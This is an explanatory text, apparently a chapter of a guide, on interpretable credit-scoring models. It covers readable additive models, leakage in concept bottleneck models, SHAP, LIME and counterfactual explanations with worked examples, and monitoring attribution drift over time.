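Additive models can also grow too long to read. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They show the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients, rather than going through the whole model. That helps with a single case, but a validator who reads six terms per case could miss a bad curve that affects few people. A program can check the direction of thousands of curves, but it cannot detect a strange pattern that nobody has written a rule for.

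The number of possible pair terms grows quickly, since n inputs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, of which the model used ten. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that even individual pair surfaces in common additive models are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to one smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as models with single-input curves and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes another option, in which experts remove or add terms after the full model is trained, accepting some loss of accuracy.

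### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organizations should stop using unreadable models for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one will do. Her first main reason is that an explanation computed separately from a model cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, the organization could use the explanation as the model. Her second is that readable models are usually about as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs.

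Cynthia Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predicted equally well. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the completed forms will contain an error. She also describes a project to predict electrical failures in New York, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

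Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models are so often about as accurate as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, as loan defaults are, many different models fit the data about equally well, so some of them are likely to be simple. The argument holds only if simple functions can approximate the complex ones. It also allows for very small models being less accurate, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, notes that they almost always lose some accuracy.

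Recent comparisons support the accuracy premise better for credit than for tables of data in general. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 performed best, with an AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method like Model A's. TabPFN-3 is a neural network pretrained on other tables, so it can predict from a lender's past loans without further training. With only 750 loans, the AUCs were 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. Rudin had written that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, but here one did best by a small margin.

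Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate almost exactly, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. A lender can correct such an error by recalibrating the model. Baesens and colleagues did not test additive models that fit a curve to each input, which Rudin would more likely recommend. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which one such model, the explainable boosting machine, performed about as well as boosted trees.

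Across other subjects, the simplest models do much worse. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results for 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. On average, the best method's error was 31% lower than that of tuned linear models and 22% lower than that of LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. The methods are also compared using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). These ratings imply that LightGBM beats the linear models about three times in four.

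Additive models can be among the most accurate readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, were among the best at predicting quantities. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 methods for predicting quantities and 7th of 32 for predicting categories. But that model included every pair of inputs, which would give a validator 190 pairs to inspect if there were 20 inputs. A version with only single-input curves did worse. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend on several inputs jointly.

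Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed whole regions of the inputs from the training data and tested the models on those regions. A lender's model might face a similar situation when a new kind of applicant appears. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. But some of its curves bent sharply where there were no data, so even a readable model can be unreliable on unfamiliar cases.

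Before the lender accepts an unreadable version of Model A, it should train a readable one and compare their AUC on its own loans. If the readable version's AUC is one or two hundredths lower, the managers can weigh the expected losses from that difference against the benefit of a model that is easier to check.

Rudin's other premise is a weaker argument against Model A than it might seem. The developers can test lines 1 to 3 on the model itself, without an approximate explanation, and can guarantee two of them with constraints. But they lose the chance to notice a fault that no line covers, such as the one involving asthma. Whether readable models also help case reviewers catch bad recommendations is a separate question.

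### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Rudin does not apply her argument about noisy data to language or images, where complex networks are much more accurate than models that can be read directly. Model B takes payslips and staff notes as input, and no set of curves over individual words would be both accurate and readable.

A concept bottleneck model is designed to make part of such a system readable. One network scores the input on concepts that people have named, such as "steady income" or "recent missed payments". A second, simple model makes the decision from those scores alone. If the file shows a missed payment that the network failed to detect, a case reviewer can correct that score, and the decision changes accordingly. The first network remains unreadable, but reviewers can compare its scores with the file.

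This works only if the scores contain what their names describe. Leakage occurs when a concept score carries extra information about the outcome. Suppose the developers train both parts together, and the network lowers "steady income" from 0.90 to 0.86 whenever a bank statement lists donations to a mosque. Both scores look right for someone with a steady income, but the decision now depends on religion. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for one concept as

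max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the outcome. The function I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. A positive result means the score contains more information about the outcome than the true concept does.

This can be completely invisible in accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same artificial table, and both were at least 99% accurate on concepts and outcomes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy. The other fell 30 percentage points below the accuracy the true concepts could support, because it had relied on information hidden in its scores.

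*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) found a larger gap on photographs. One dataset labels 40 object parts for 158 kinds of object, too few to tell the kinds apart, and a classifier given the true labels was right only about 12% of the time. Models that passed graded scores for the parts to their final step reached 71–75%, so most of their accuracy came from something other than the named parts. Models that passed only yes-or-no answers reached 9–10% and showed almost no leakage. On bird photographs with a fuller list of concepts, yes-or-no models scored 72–73%, about the same as an ordinary network. Preventing leakage may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if the concepts cover what the decision needs.

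*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects that when the list of concepts is incomplete, nobody has defined interpretability clearly enough to show that leakage reduces it. By common measures, a leaky model can look as interpretable as a strict one. That may justify leakage where accuracy matters most, but it does not help the lender, whose standard forbids certain considerations whether or not they are on the model's list of concepts.

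*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simple test of whether a model decides by the meaning of its concepts. It shuffles the concept labels among the training cases and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. A low leakage score alone is weaker evidence. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, against 0.05 to 0.11 for three others, but only because it predicted the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts.

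For loan files, the lender could start with yes-or-no concepts that staff can verify, train the two parts separately and run the shuffling test on its own data. If the model is much less accurate than Model B, the list probably leaves out something that matters. The managers can then check whether the standard permits the missing concept before they add it.

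## Explanations computed after the decision

If the lender keeps the original Model A, nobody can tell how it reached a score by reading its hundreds of trees. But the developers can run the model on any application, and a separate program can use those runs to work out an explanation after the model has produced its score. Researchers call these explanations post hoc. Four kinds are common, and each is used to answer a different question.

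| Technique | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| SHAP | How much did each input move this applicant's score away from the average? |
| LIME | How does the score change among applications close to this one? |
| Surrogate tree | Which few rules reproduce most of the model's outputs? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What small change to this application would have changed the decision? |

A validator has a different question, namely whether the model keeps to the reasoning standard.

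### Shapley values

SHAP gives every input a feature attribution, a number for how much that input contributed to one output. An input's contribution is hard to determine in a model like Model A, where it depends on the other inputs. In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley addressed the similar problem of how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. In his solution, the players join one at a time, and each player's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order.

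For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is what input i adds to that score.

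Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.
- An input that is missing from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, the input's attribution does not fall.

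### An applicant with a high income and high debts

Suppose the lender converts Model A's estimate into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning lower risk. An applicant has a high income and a higher debt ratio than anyone in the developers' comparison group. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that length of employment and postcode are fixed, so only income and debt ratio can be unknown.

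| Known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 40 |
| Income | 55 |
| Debt ratio | 30 |
| Both inputs | 60 |

If income comes first, it adds 15 points and the debt ratio then adds 5. If the debt ratio comes first, it takes away 10 points and income then adds 30. Averaging the two orders gives income +22.5 and the debt ratio −2.5. These sum to 20, the difference between this applicant's score of 60 and the average of 40.

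Once the income is known, the high debt ratio raises the score by 5 points, even though under line 1 of the standard a higher debt ratio must never lower the estimated risk. A manager would probably still approve of the attributions, because in them the debts seem to have counted slightly against the applicant. A narrative written from them would give the same impression.

This breaches line 1. The 55 in the table is the average score this applicant would get with other people's debt ratios, all of which are lower. If the model satisfied line 1, each of those scores would be at least 60, and so would their average. At least one lower debt ratio must therefore give this applicant a worse score.

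The breach doesn't show in the attribution because the attribution averages the effect of the debt ratio at this applicant's income (+5) with its effect across people of all incomes (−10). The developers can avoid this by showing the separate differences as well as their average. Model A has four inputs, so there are only eight differences to show for each input.

### How SHAP fills in unknown inputs

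Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a program has to put something in its place. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any kind of model, does this with other people's data:

1. The developers choose a comparison population, such as 1,000 recent applicants.
2. The program picks a random set of inputs to treat as known.
3. It keeps the applicant's own values for those inputs and copies the rest from each comparison applicant in turn. It runs the model on all these composites and averages the scores.
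4. It repeats this for many sets of inputs.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression to the averages, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The program samples because the number of sets doubles with every added input, and 20 inputs give more than a million. Model A's four inputs give only 16, so the developers can evaluate every set and get exact values for the chosen comparison population.

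### LIME and surrogate trees

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates a model near one case with a simple formula:

1. The program makes thousands of variants of the application by changing its inputs at random.
2. It runs the model on every variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
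4. It fits a linear formula with few inputs to the model's scores and reports the coefficients.

The fit minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants z, where f(z) is the model's score and g(z) is the formula's. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from z to the real application. The developers decide what counts as close by choosing σ. This choice matters for Model A because its score changes only at the thresholds in its trees, so a narrow neighbourhood may contain no change in score, while a wide one averages over several.

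LIME can reveal that a model relies on something nobody thought to forbid. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody could have told from the test accuracy that the classifier would have failed on posts from anywhere else.

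A surrogate tree describes the whole model instead of one case. The developers run Model A on several thousand applications and fit a single shallow tree to its scores, rather than to the borrowers' later defaults. They then measure how often the tree and the model agree on other applications. The disagreements could all fall on one group, such as the people in the factory town, so a manager should check which applicants they affect before relying on the tree.

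### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how an application would have to differ for the model to give another result. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use, an applicant whom a lender refused with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a case, a program searches for an altered application x′ that minimizes

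λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score needed and d measures how different the two applications are. The program raises λ, the importance of reaching the needed score, until the result is close enough to it. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result. Wachter and colleagues used neural networks, which have slopes for the search to follow. Model A has none, so its developers would try values between the thresholds instead.

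The answer depends heavily on how d is defined. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain distance, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. When they divided each change by how much that input usually varies, the search left the average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. Some runs also produced fractional or negative values for race, until the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data.

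For both Black students in the example, the counterfactuals included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a refused applicant's counterfactual may change only income even if Model A relies on postcode.

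### The comparison population

SHAP's attributions can change completely while the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the developers compare the highly indebted applicant only with other people who have high incomes. The expected score might then be 52 with neither input known, 55 with income known, 57 with the debt ratio known and 60 with both. The attributions become +3 for income and +5 for the debt ratio, so the breach of line 1 is now visible.

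Both sets of attributions are correct for their own comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method depends on assumptions like this choice of comparison, and proposes a checklist for reporting them. The lender should write down its comparison population and the reason for choosing it. This record matters even more for anyone who tracks attributions over time, because if the comparison population changes along with the applicants, the attributions can change even though the model is the same. Tools from Amazon and Google do this kind of tracking, according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024).

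### Correlated inputs and impossible applicants

Some of Kernel SHAP's composites describe people who could not exist. For example, the program may combine one person's income of zero with another's debt ratio of 30%, although a person with no income cannot spend 30% of their income on debts. The training data contained no such person, so the model's score for the composite is close to arbitrary, but the program still includes it in the average.

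The alternative is to average only over real people who share the applicant's known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, then assumed that the inputs are independent of each other to simplify the calculation. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only if that assumption is true.

Averaging over real people also has a drawback, since it can give an attribution to an input the model ignores. If Model A ignored length of employment, for example, knowing an applicant's length of employment would still change the expected score, because employment and income are correlated. A validator who wants to know what the model does with an input should therefore use composites and check how many of them are realistic.

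Developers can also attribute the score to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, and shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed. The lender could report one number for income and employment together. That number would be more reliable, but it would be useless for checking line 2, which concerns employment alone.

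### Random variation and data preparation

Methods that sample can give different answers for the same case. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this on a random forest, another model made of many trees, that used census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people several times with different random samples and compared how the runs ranked the inputs. The median correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means identical rankings. Kernel SHAP used about 60,000 composites per explanation, against 5,000 variants for LIME, so extra computing may account for part of its advantage. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data.

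This is the easiest limit for developers to reduce. Exact calculation removes the sampling noise for Model A, and programs written for trees make SHAP practical for many larger tree models. Where sampling is unavoidable, the developers can repeat each explanation and ignore differences no larger than those between the repeats.

Data preparation also affects attributions. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of three equally wide bands before giving them to the forest. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. For 94%, the class stayed the same but SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than nearly all of the differences between repeated runs. The three most important inputs typically stayed the same, so a case reviewer who reads only those would notice nothing. But a manager who compares the sizes of attributions from one quarter to the next could mistake a change in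 rounding for a change in the model.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 said they had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal in one explanation and a reason against it in another.

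Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several models. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants and another described US defendants scored by COMPAS. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

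Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions. LIME measures a slope near the applicant, while SHAP measures a difference from a population, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Developers can learn more from a disagreement if both methods use the same comparison population and treat unknown inputs the same way. Any remaining difference then points to sampling error or a poor approximation. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since two programs calculating Shapley values would both give −2.5 for the applicant with high debts.

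### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Even exact attributions may not answer the question a manager has in mind. Suppose someone wants to know from an attribution alone whether raising an input would raise or lower a model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a test with two possible errors. Let specificity be the chance of answering correctly when the output rises, and sensitivity the chance of answering correctly when it falls, each for the model on which the test does worst. For SHAP and similar methods, applied to models as flexible as neural networks, they prove that

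specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does just as well, with 0.5 for both. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, and which treat each curve on its own when the model is a sum of separate curves. The proof works because SHAP also depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant. A flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and still receive any attribution, if its behaviour elsewhere in the comparison population is adjusted to match. Two models can therefore have the same attribution for income even though a higher income raises the score in one and lowers it in the other.

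Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP can mislead outside the theorem's worst case, which real training may not produce. For a family of simple curves with random coefficients, they show that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and measured the true effects by moving inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some tabular datasets but were close to guessing on images.

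The theorem assumes that the models can form sloped lines, so it does not cover Model A, whose score moves in steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for trees. In that paper, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. This is a weak requirement, but SHAP does not meet it for trees of unlimited depth, however many applicants' explanations a person collects. SHAP does meet it if the depth has a known limit. A sum of 300 trees with three levels each can be written as one tree with at most 900 levels, so SHAP is informative for a model like that, but only in the sense that it rules out some pattern of outputs.

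Günther and colleagues obtain a similar result for counterfactuals. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every closer application gets the same decision as the real application, which is useful to know even about a very complex model. Most search programs cannot guarantee that they have found the nearest counterfactual, but Model A's developers can do so for changes to income and debt ratio by trying every combination of values between the thresholds.

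Explanations also become more useful when the reader knows something else about the model. If the developers constrain Model A so that higher debt ratios never raise the score, none of the differences used to calculate the debt attribution can be positive for an applicant with the highest debt ratio in the comparison group. The sign of the attribution can then no longer hide a breach, but the constraint already guarantees line 1.

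Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering specific questions by running the model itself. In their example, a model has ten inputs and its output cannot change faster than they do. With about 20,000 runs, a test can detect when a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, succeeding more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. This calculation does not apply to Model A, whose output can jump, but the developers can use its thresholds to see where to look. For lines 1 to 3 of the standard, direct tests are better evidence than attributions. SHAP and LIME are more useful for finding influences that no line covers, which the developers can then test directly.

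A provider can make post hoc explanations look acceptable even when the model's actual reasons for a decision are unacceptable.

### Testing whether attributions are faithful

In the simplest test, the developers take the input that has the largest attribution, replace its value with other people's values, and check whether the score changes more than when they replace the other inputs. They can also check whether the score moves in the expected direction. For the applicant with high debts, an attribution of −2.5 suggests that replacing the debt ratio would raise the score, but the score falls from 60 to 55, which exposes the problem that the attribution had hidden. However, the result depends on the replacement values, which can again create impossible applicants. SHAP relies on the same kind of replacement, so the test also tends to favour it over methods that work differently.

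Another test, called remove and retrain, avoids unfamiliar composites. The developers delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model without them and measure how much accuracy falls. Krishna and colleagues point out that people who use these explanations often have no access to the model, so they cannot run this test. The test also evaluates a different model from the one that made the decisions. If income is deleted, the new model may rely on employment instead, so accuracy may barely fall even though the original model relied heavily on income.

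Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose rules they already know. An additive model is convenient because SHAP should return the value of each input's curve minus that curve's average. But passing this test is weak evidence that the method works on Model A, whose inputs interact, and Krishna and colleagues note that the true contributions are usually unknown for models in real use. The lender can run a more relevant test by adding a known rule to a copy of Model A. If the developers subtract 10 points from the score of everyone in one postcode, the SHAP attribution to postcode should fall by nearly 10 for applicants who live there. A program that misses this rule is faulty, but one that finds it could still give a misleading average where inputs interact.

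The quality scores that come with these methods are easier to obtain but show less. In Patel's experiment, every set of SHAP attributions added up to the right total, as the method guarantees, including the misleading attributions for the applicant with high debts. LIME's score is the share of the variation in the model's nearby outputs that its formula reproduces. The median share was 54.5%, and for a fifth of the explanations the share was below half. The median hardly moved even when the change to age bands clearly altered LIME's attribution to age. A low score is a good reason to discard an explanation, but an explanation can score highly without being faithful.

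## Detecting changes in explanations over time

A set of SHAP attributions describes how Model A behaves on applications from one period. If the developers recompute the attributions each month, they can look for attribution drift, a change in how much the model's outputs depend on each input.

### Data drift, attribution drift and falling accuracy

Each of these changes can happen without the other two.

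| What happens at the lender | Inputs | Attributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants have been in their job for 30 years and fewer for 22. No tree in Model A has a threshold between those values, and both groups repay equally well. | Change | Same | Same |
| The developers retrain Model A. On the same applications, the new version relies on postcode where the old one relied on the debt ratio. | Same | Change | Same |
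| A recession begins, and the same kinds of applicants default more often. | Same | Same | Falls |

The longer employment does not change the attributions because Model A gives the same score for 22 years of employment as for 30, whatever the other inputs are. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes a similar case with simulated data. Shifting an input that had no relation to the outcome changed neither the model's predictions nor its attributions, although a statistical test on the input detected the shift. A lender that sets an alarm on every change in its inputs will investigate many changes that affect no decision.

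The recession is a more serious problem for anyone who monitors attributions. An attribution depends on the model, the application and the comparison population, so if those stay the same, the attributions do too, however many borrowers default. In Mougan Navarro's example of a linear model, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome changes the attributions only once the model is retrained after that change.

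Attributions can also stay the same even when the inputs change and accuracy falls sharply. Taly and Sato (2021) give an example in *Monitoring feature attributions* with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The model uses only the first input. It is always right on the training data, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong in use, where the second input is always 1. Its attribution to the second input is zero throughout. The developers would find this fault by monitoring the inputs.

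Attribution drift is better evidence about a model's reasons than about its accuracy. Decker and colleagues consider it unclear when such drift reliably signals a fall in performance. They propose estimating the fall and dividing it among the inputs that shifted. Their program matches each new case with similar old ones, swaps in the old values for some inputs at a time, and records how the model's estimated error changes. But they note that nobody can estimate performance without outcomes if any kind of change is possible, so this method could also fail in the recession.

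### Storing a baseline

To detect drift, the developers need a record of what the attributions looked like when the managers approved the model:

1. They choose a reference set, such as 1,000 applications that they did not use to train the model.
2. They compute the SHAP attributions for every application in the set.
3. For each input, they drop the plus and minus signs, so that opposite effects do not cancel out, and take the average.
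4. They store the averages together with the individual attributions, the model version, the comparison population and the SHAP settings.
5. Each month, they repeat the calculation on new applications with the same comparison population and settings.

Google's service uses average absolute attributions too. As Taly and Sato point out, these are in the same units as the prediction, so a manager can read a change in them as a number of points on the score. Many reports convert the averages into shares that add up to 1. Shares are easier to compare but can mislead. If postcode contributes 2 points out of 20 at first and 2 out of 10 later, its share doubles although its effect is the same. The developers should keep both the averages and the shares.

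An organization also has to decide whether to compare each month with the original baseline or with the month before. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes comparisons with the training data or with earlier use of the model. Comparing with the previous month is good for catching sudden faults but can miss slow change. If postcode's share rises by 0.02 a month, no single month looks unusual, but a comparison with the original baseline would show a rise of 0.20 after ten months.

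Stable attributions show only that the way the model reaches its decisions has not changed. If Model A already breached the postcode line when the developers stored the baseline, it can keep breaching that line for years without its attributions drifting. The validator should therefore test the model against the reasoning standard before anyone treats its attributions as a baseline.

### Comparing rankings

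Suppose these are Model A's average attributions, as shares:

| Input | Baseline | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Length of employment | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Postcode | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Postcode has tripled and moved from last place to second. Whether the lender gets an alert depends on the measure it uses.

The simplest measure is the overlap between the lists of most important inputs then and now, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Model A's top three inputs were income, debt ratio and employment, and are now income, postcode and debt ratio. Two inputs are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the overlap is 0.50. If each list included all four of Model A's inputs, the overlap would always be 1, so the measure is useful only when the lists leave out some inputs.

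Rank agreement is the fraction of inputs that keep the same place in the ranking. Only income has kept its place, so the agreement is 1/4, or 0.25. This measure reacts strongly to small changes. If two inputs have shares of 0.251 and 0.249, they can swap places from one month to the next by chance, and that swap alone lowers the agreement for four inputs to 0.50.

Amazon's Model Monitor uses a third measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from the evaluation of search engines. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, explain that they wanted a measure that reacts more when an input with a high baseline attribution falls in the ranking than when a minor one falls equally far. The program puts the inputs in this month's order, takes each one's baseline attribution and divides it by a number that grows with its place:

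DCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the input in place i this month and a(fᵢ) is its attribution in the baseline. The program then divides the result by the same sum for the baseline order, so an unchanged ranking scores 1. For Model A:

This month's order: 0.40/1 + 0.10/1.585 + 0.30/2 + 0.20/2.322 = 0.699

Baseline order: 0.40/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2.322 = 0.732

NDCG = 0.699 / 0.732 = 0.955

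The service sends an alert when the score is below 0.90, according to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, so the lender would not receive one. As long as income stays first, no reordering of the other three inputs can bring the score below 0.94. This month's attributions affect the score only through their order, so postcode could also have risen from 0.10 to just under employment's share without changing the score.

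The measure works as its designers intended, but the lender has a different purpose. The designers wanted an early sign that a model's predictions might be getting worse, and the inputs that mattered most in the baseline are a sensible place to look for one. An input that the standard restricts should have a low baseline attribution, so NDCG gives it little weight.

### A separate limit for postcode

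The lender can avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for postcode. If postcode's share varied between 0.08 and 0.12 in the model's first year, the developers might set the limit at 0.15, and this month's 0.30 would trigger an alert. Google Cloud supports a separate limit for each input, with a default of 0.3. Postcode's rise from 0.10 to 0.30 would not exceed that default, so the lender should not rely on it.

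AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers in July 2026, along with Clarify, the tool that computes its attributions. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises customers to run the SHAP software directly and track attribution drift on a schedule. One of the replacements in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* sends an alert when it detects drift in any input the customer has named as critical. That alert covers input values, but the lender could use the same design for attributions.

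An average over all applicants can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants live in the town with the closed factory, and the average contribution of postcode to their scores rises from 2 points to 12. The average over all applicants rises by only 0.2 points. The developers can look for such changes by computing the average for each district, although averages for districts with few applicants will vary a lot by chance.

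Nigenda and colleagues used census data to measure how the number of cases affects the accuracy of an alarm for a fairness measure. With about 2,000 records, the alarm was almost always correct. With about 200, it was correct more than 80% of the time when the bias was large or within the permitted range, and somewhat less often when the bias was moderate. They did not run the same test for attributions. The lender can estimate chance variation by drawing random samples from its own baseline applications and measuring how much their averages differ.

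The alert should also show people what to look at. The 13 practitioners interviewed for *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) wanted clear findings that they could act on. A manager can do little with a message that NDCG has fallen to 0.89. The validator knows where to begin if the message reports that postcode's contribution to the average score has risen from 2 points to 6, mostly in three districts. The next step is to substitute postcodes in applications from those districts and check the results against line 3.

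### A classifier that tells old explanations from new

Averages and rankings discard most of the information in the individual attributions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, the paper on which the thesis builds, use all of it. Their method trains a second model to guess whether an attribution comes from the old applications or the new ones:

1. The developers collect the attributions for the baseline applications and label them "old". They label this month's "new".
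2. They train a simple classifier on half of the combined set, using only the attributions.
3. They test it on the other half and compute its AUC.

If the AUC is close to 0.5, the classifier separates the two sets of explanations about as well as chance, so it has detected no change. A higher AUC means the explanations have changed, and the classifier's weights show which inputs' attributions differ most between the two sets.

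Comparing explanations over time can detect changes that developers would miss by checking each input separately. Mougan and colleagues simulated two inputs that were unrelated at first and then had a correlation of 0.2, while the distribution of each input stayed the same. The outcome depended on the product of the two. With 50,000 cases in each set, tests on the separate inputs found no change, but the attributions to both inputs had clearly changed. At the lender, something similar would happen if people with high incomes started to have high debts, while the spread of incomes and the spread of debts stayed the same.

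Attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. In another of their simulations, the model adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. When the inputs swap ranges, the sums are distributed exactly as before, but each input now contributes a different amount. A lender that monitors only its approval rate would miss a change like this.

To test the method on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The classifier found the smallest change in California itself and the largest in Puerto Rico, where attributions to citizenship status had changed most. The result is plausible, but nobody knows how much the explanations should have changed in each place, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations.

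The paper uses a linear classifier for simplicity, but this can miss some changes. If postcode begins to raise some applicants' scores and lower others' by larger amounts than before, its average signed attribution can stay at zero, and the classifier will not detect the change. The developers can add the attributions' absolute values as extra columns or use a tree-based classifier. They should also report the AUC instead of a significance test, because with tens of thousands of applications even a trivial change is statistically significant.

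### Google's recommendation service in 2019

The best-known success of attribution monitoring dates from October 2019. According to Taly and Sato, a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users. One input had suddenly become less important to a model's predictions, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. Another team produced that input, and a change to Google's infrastructure had left it missing in many cases. After Gruia retrained the model, two other inputs became more important and the accuracy recovered.

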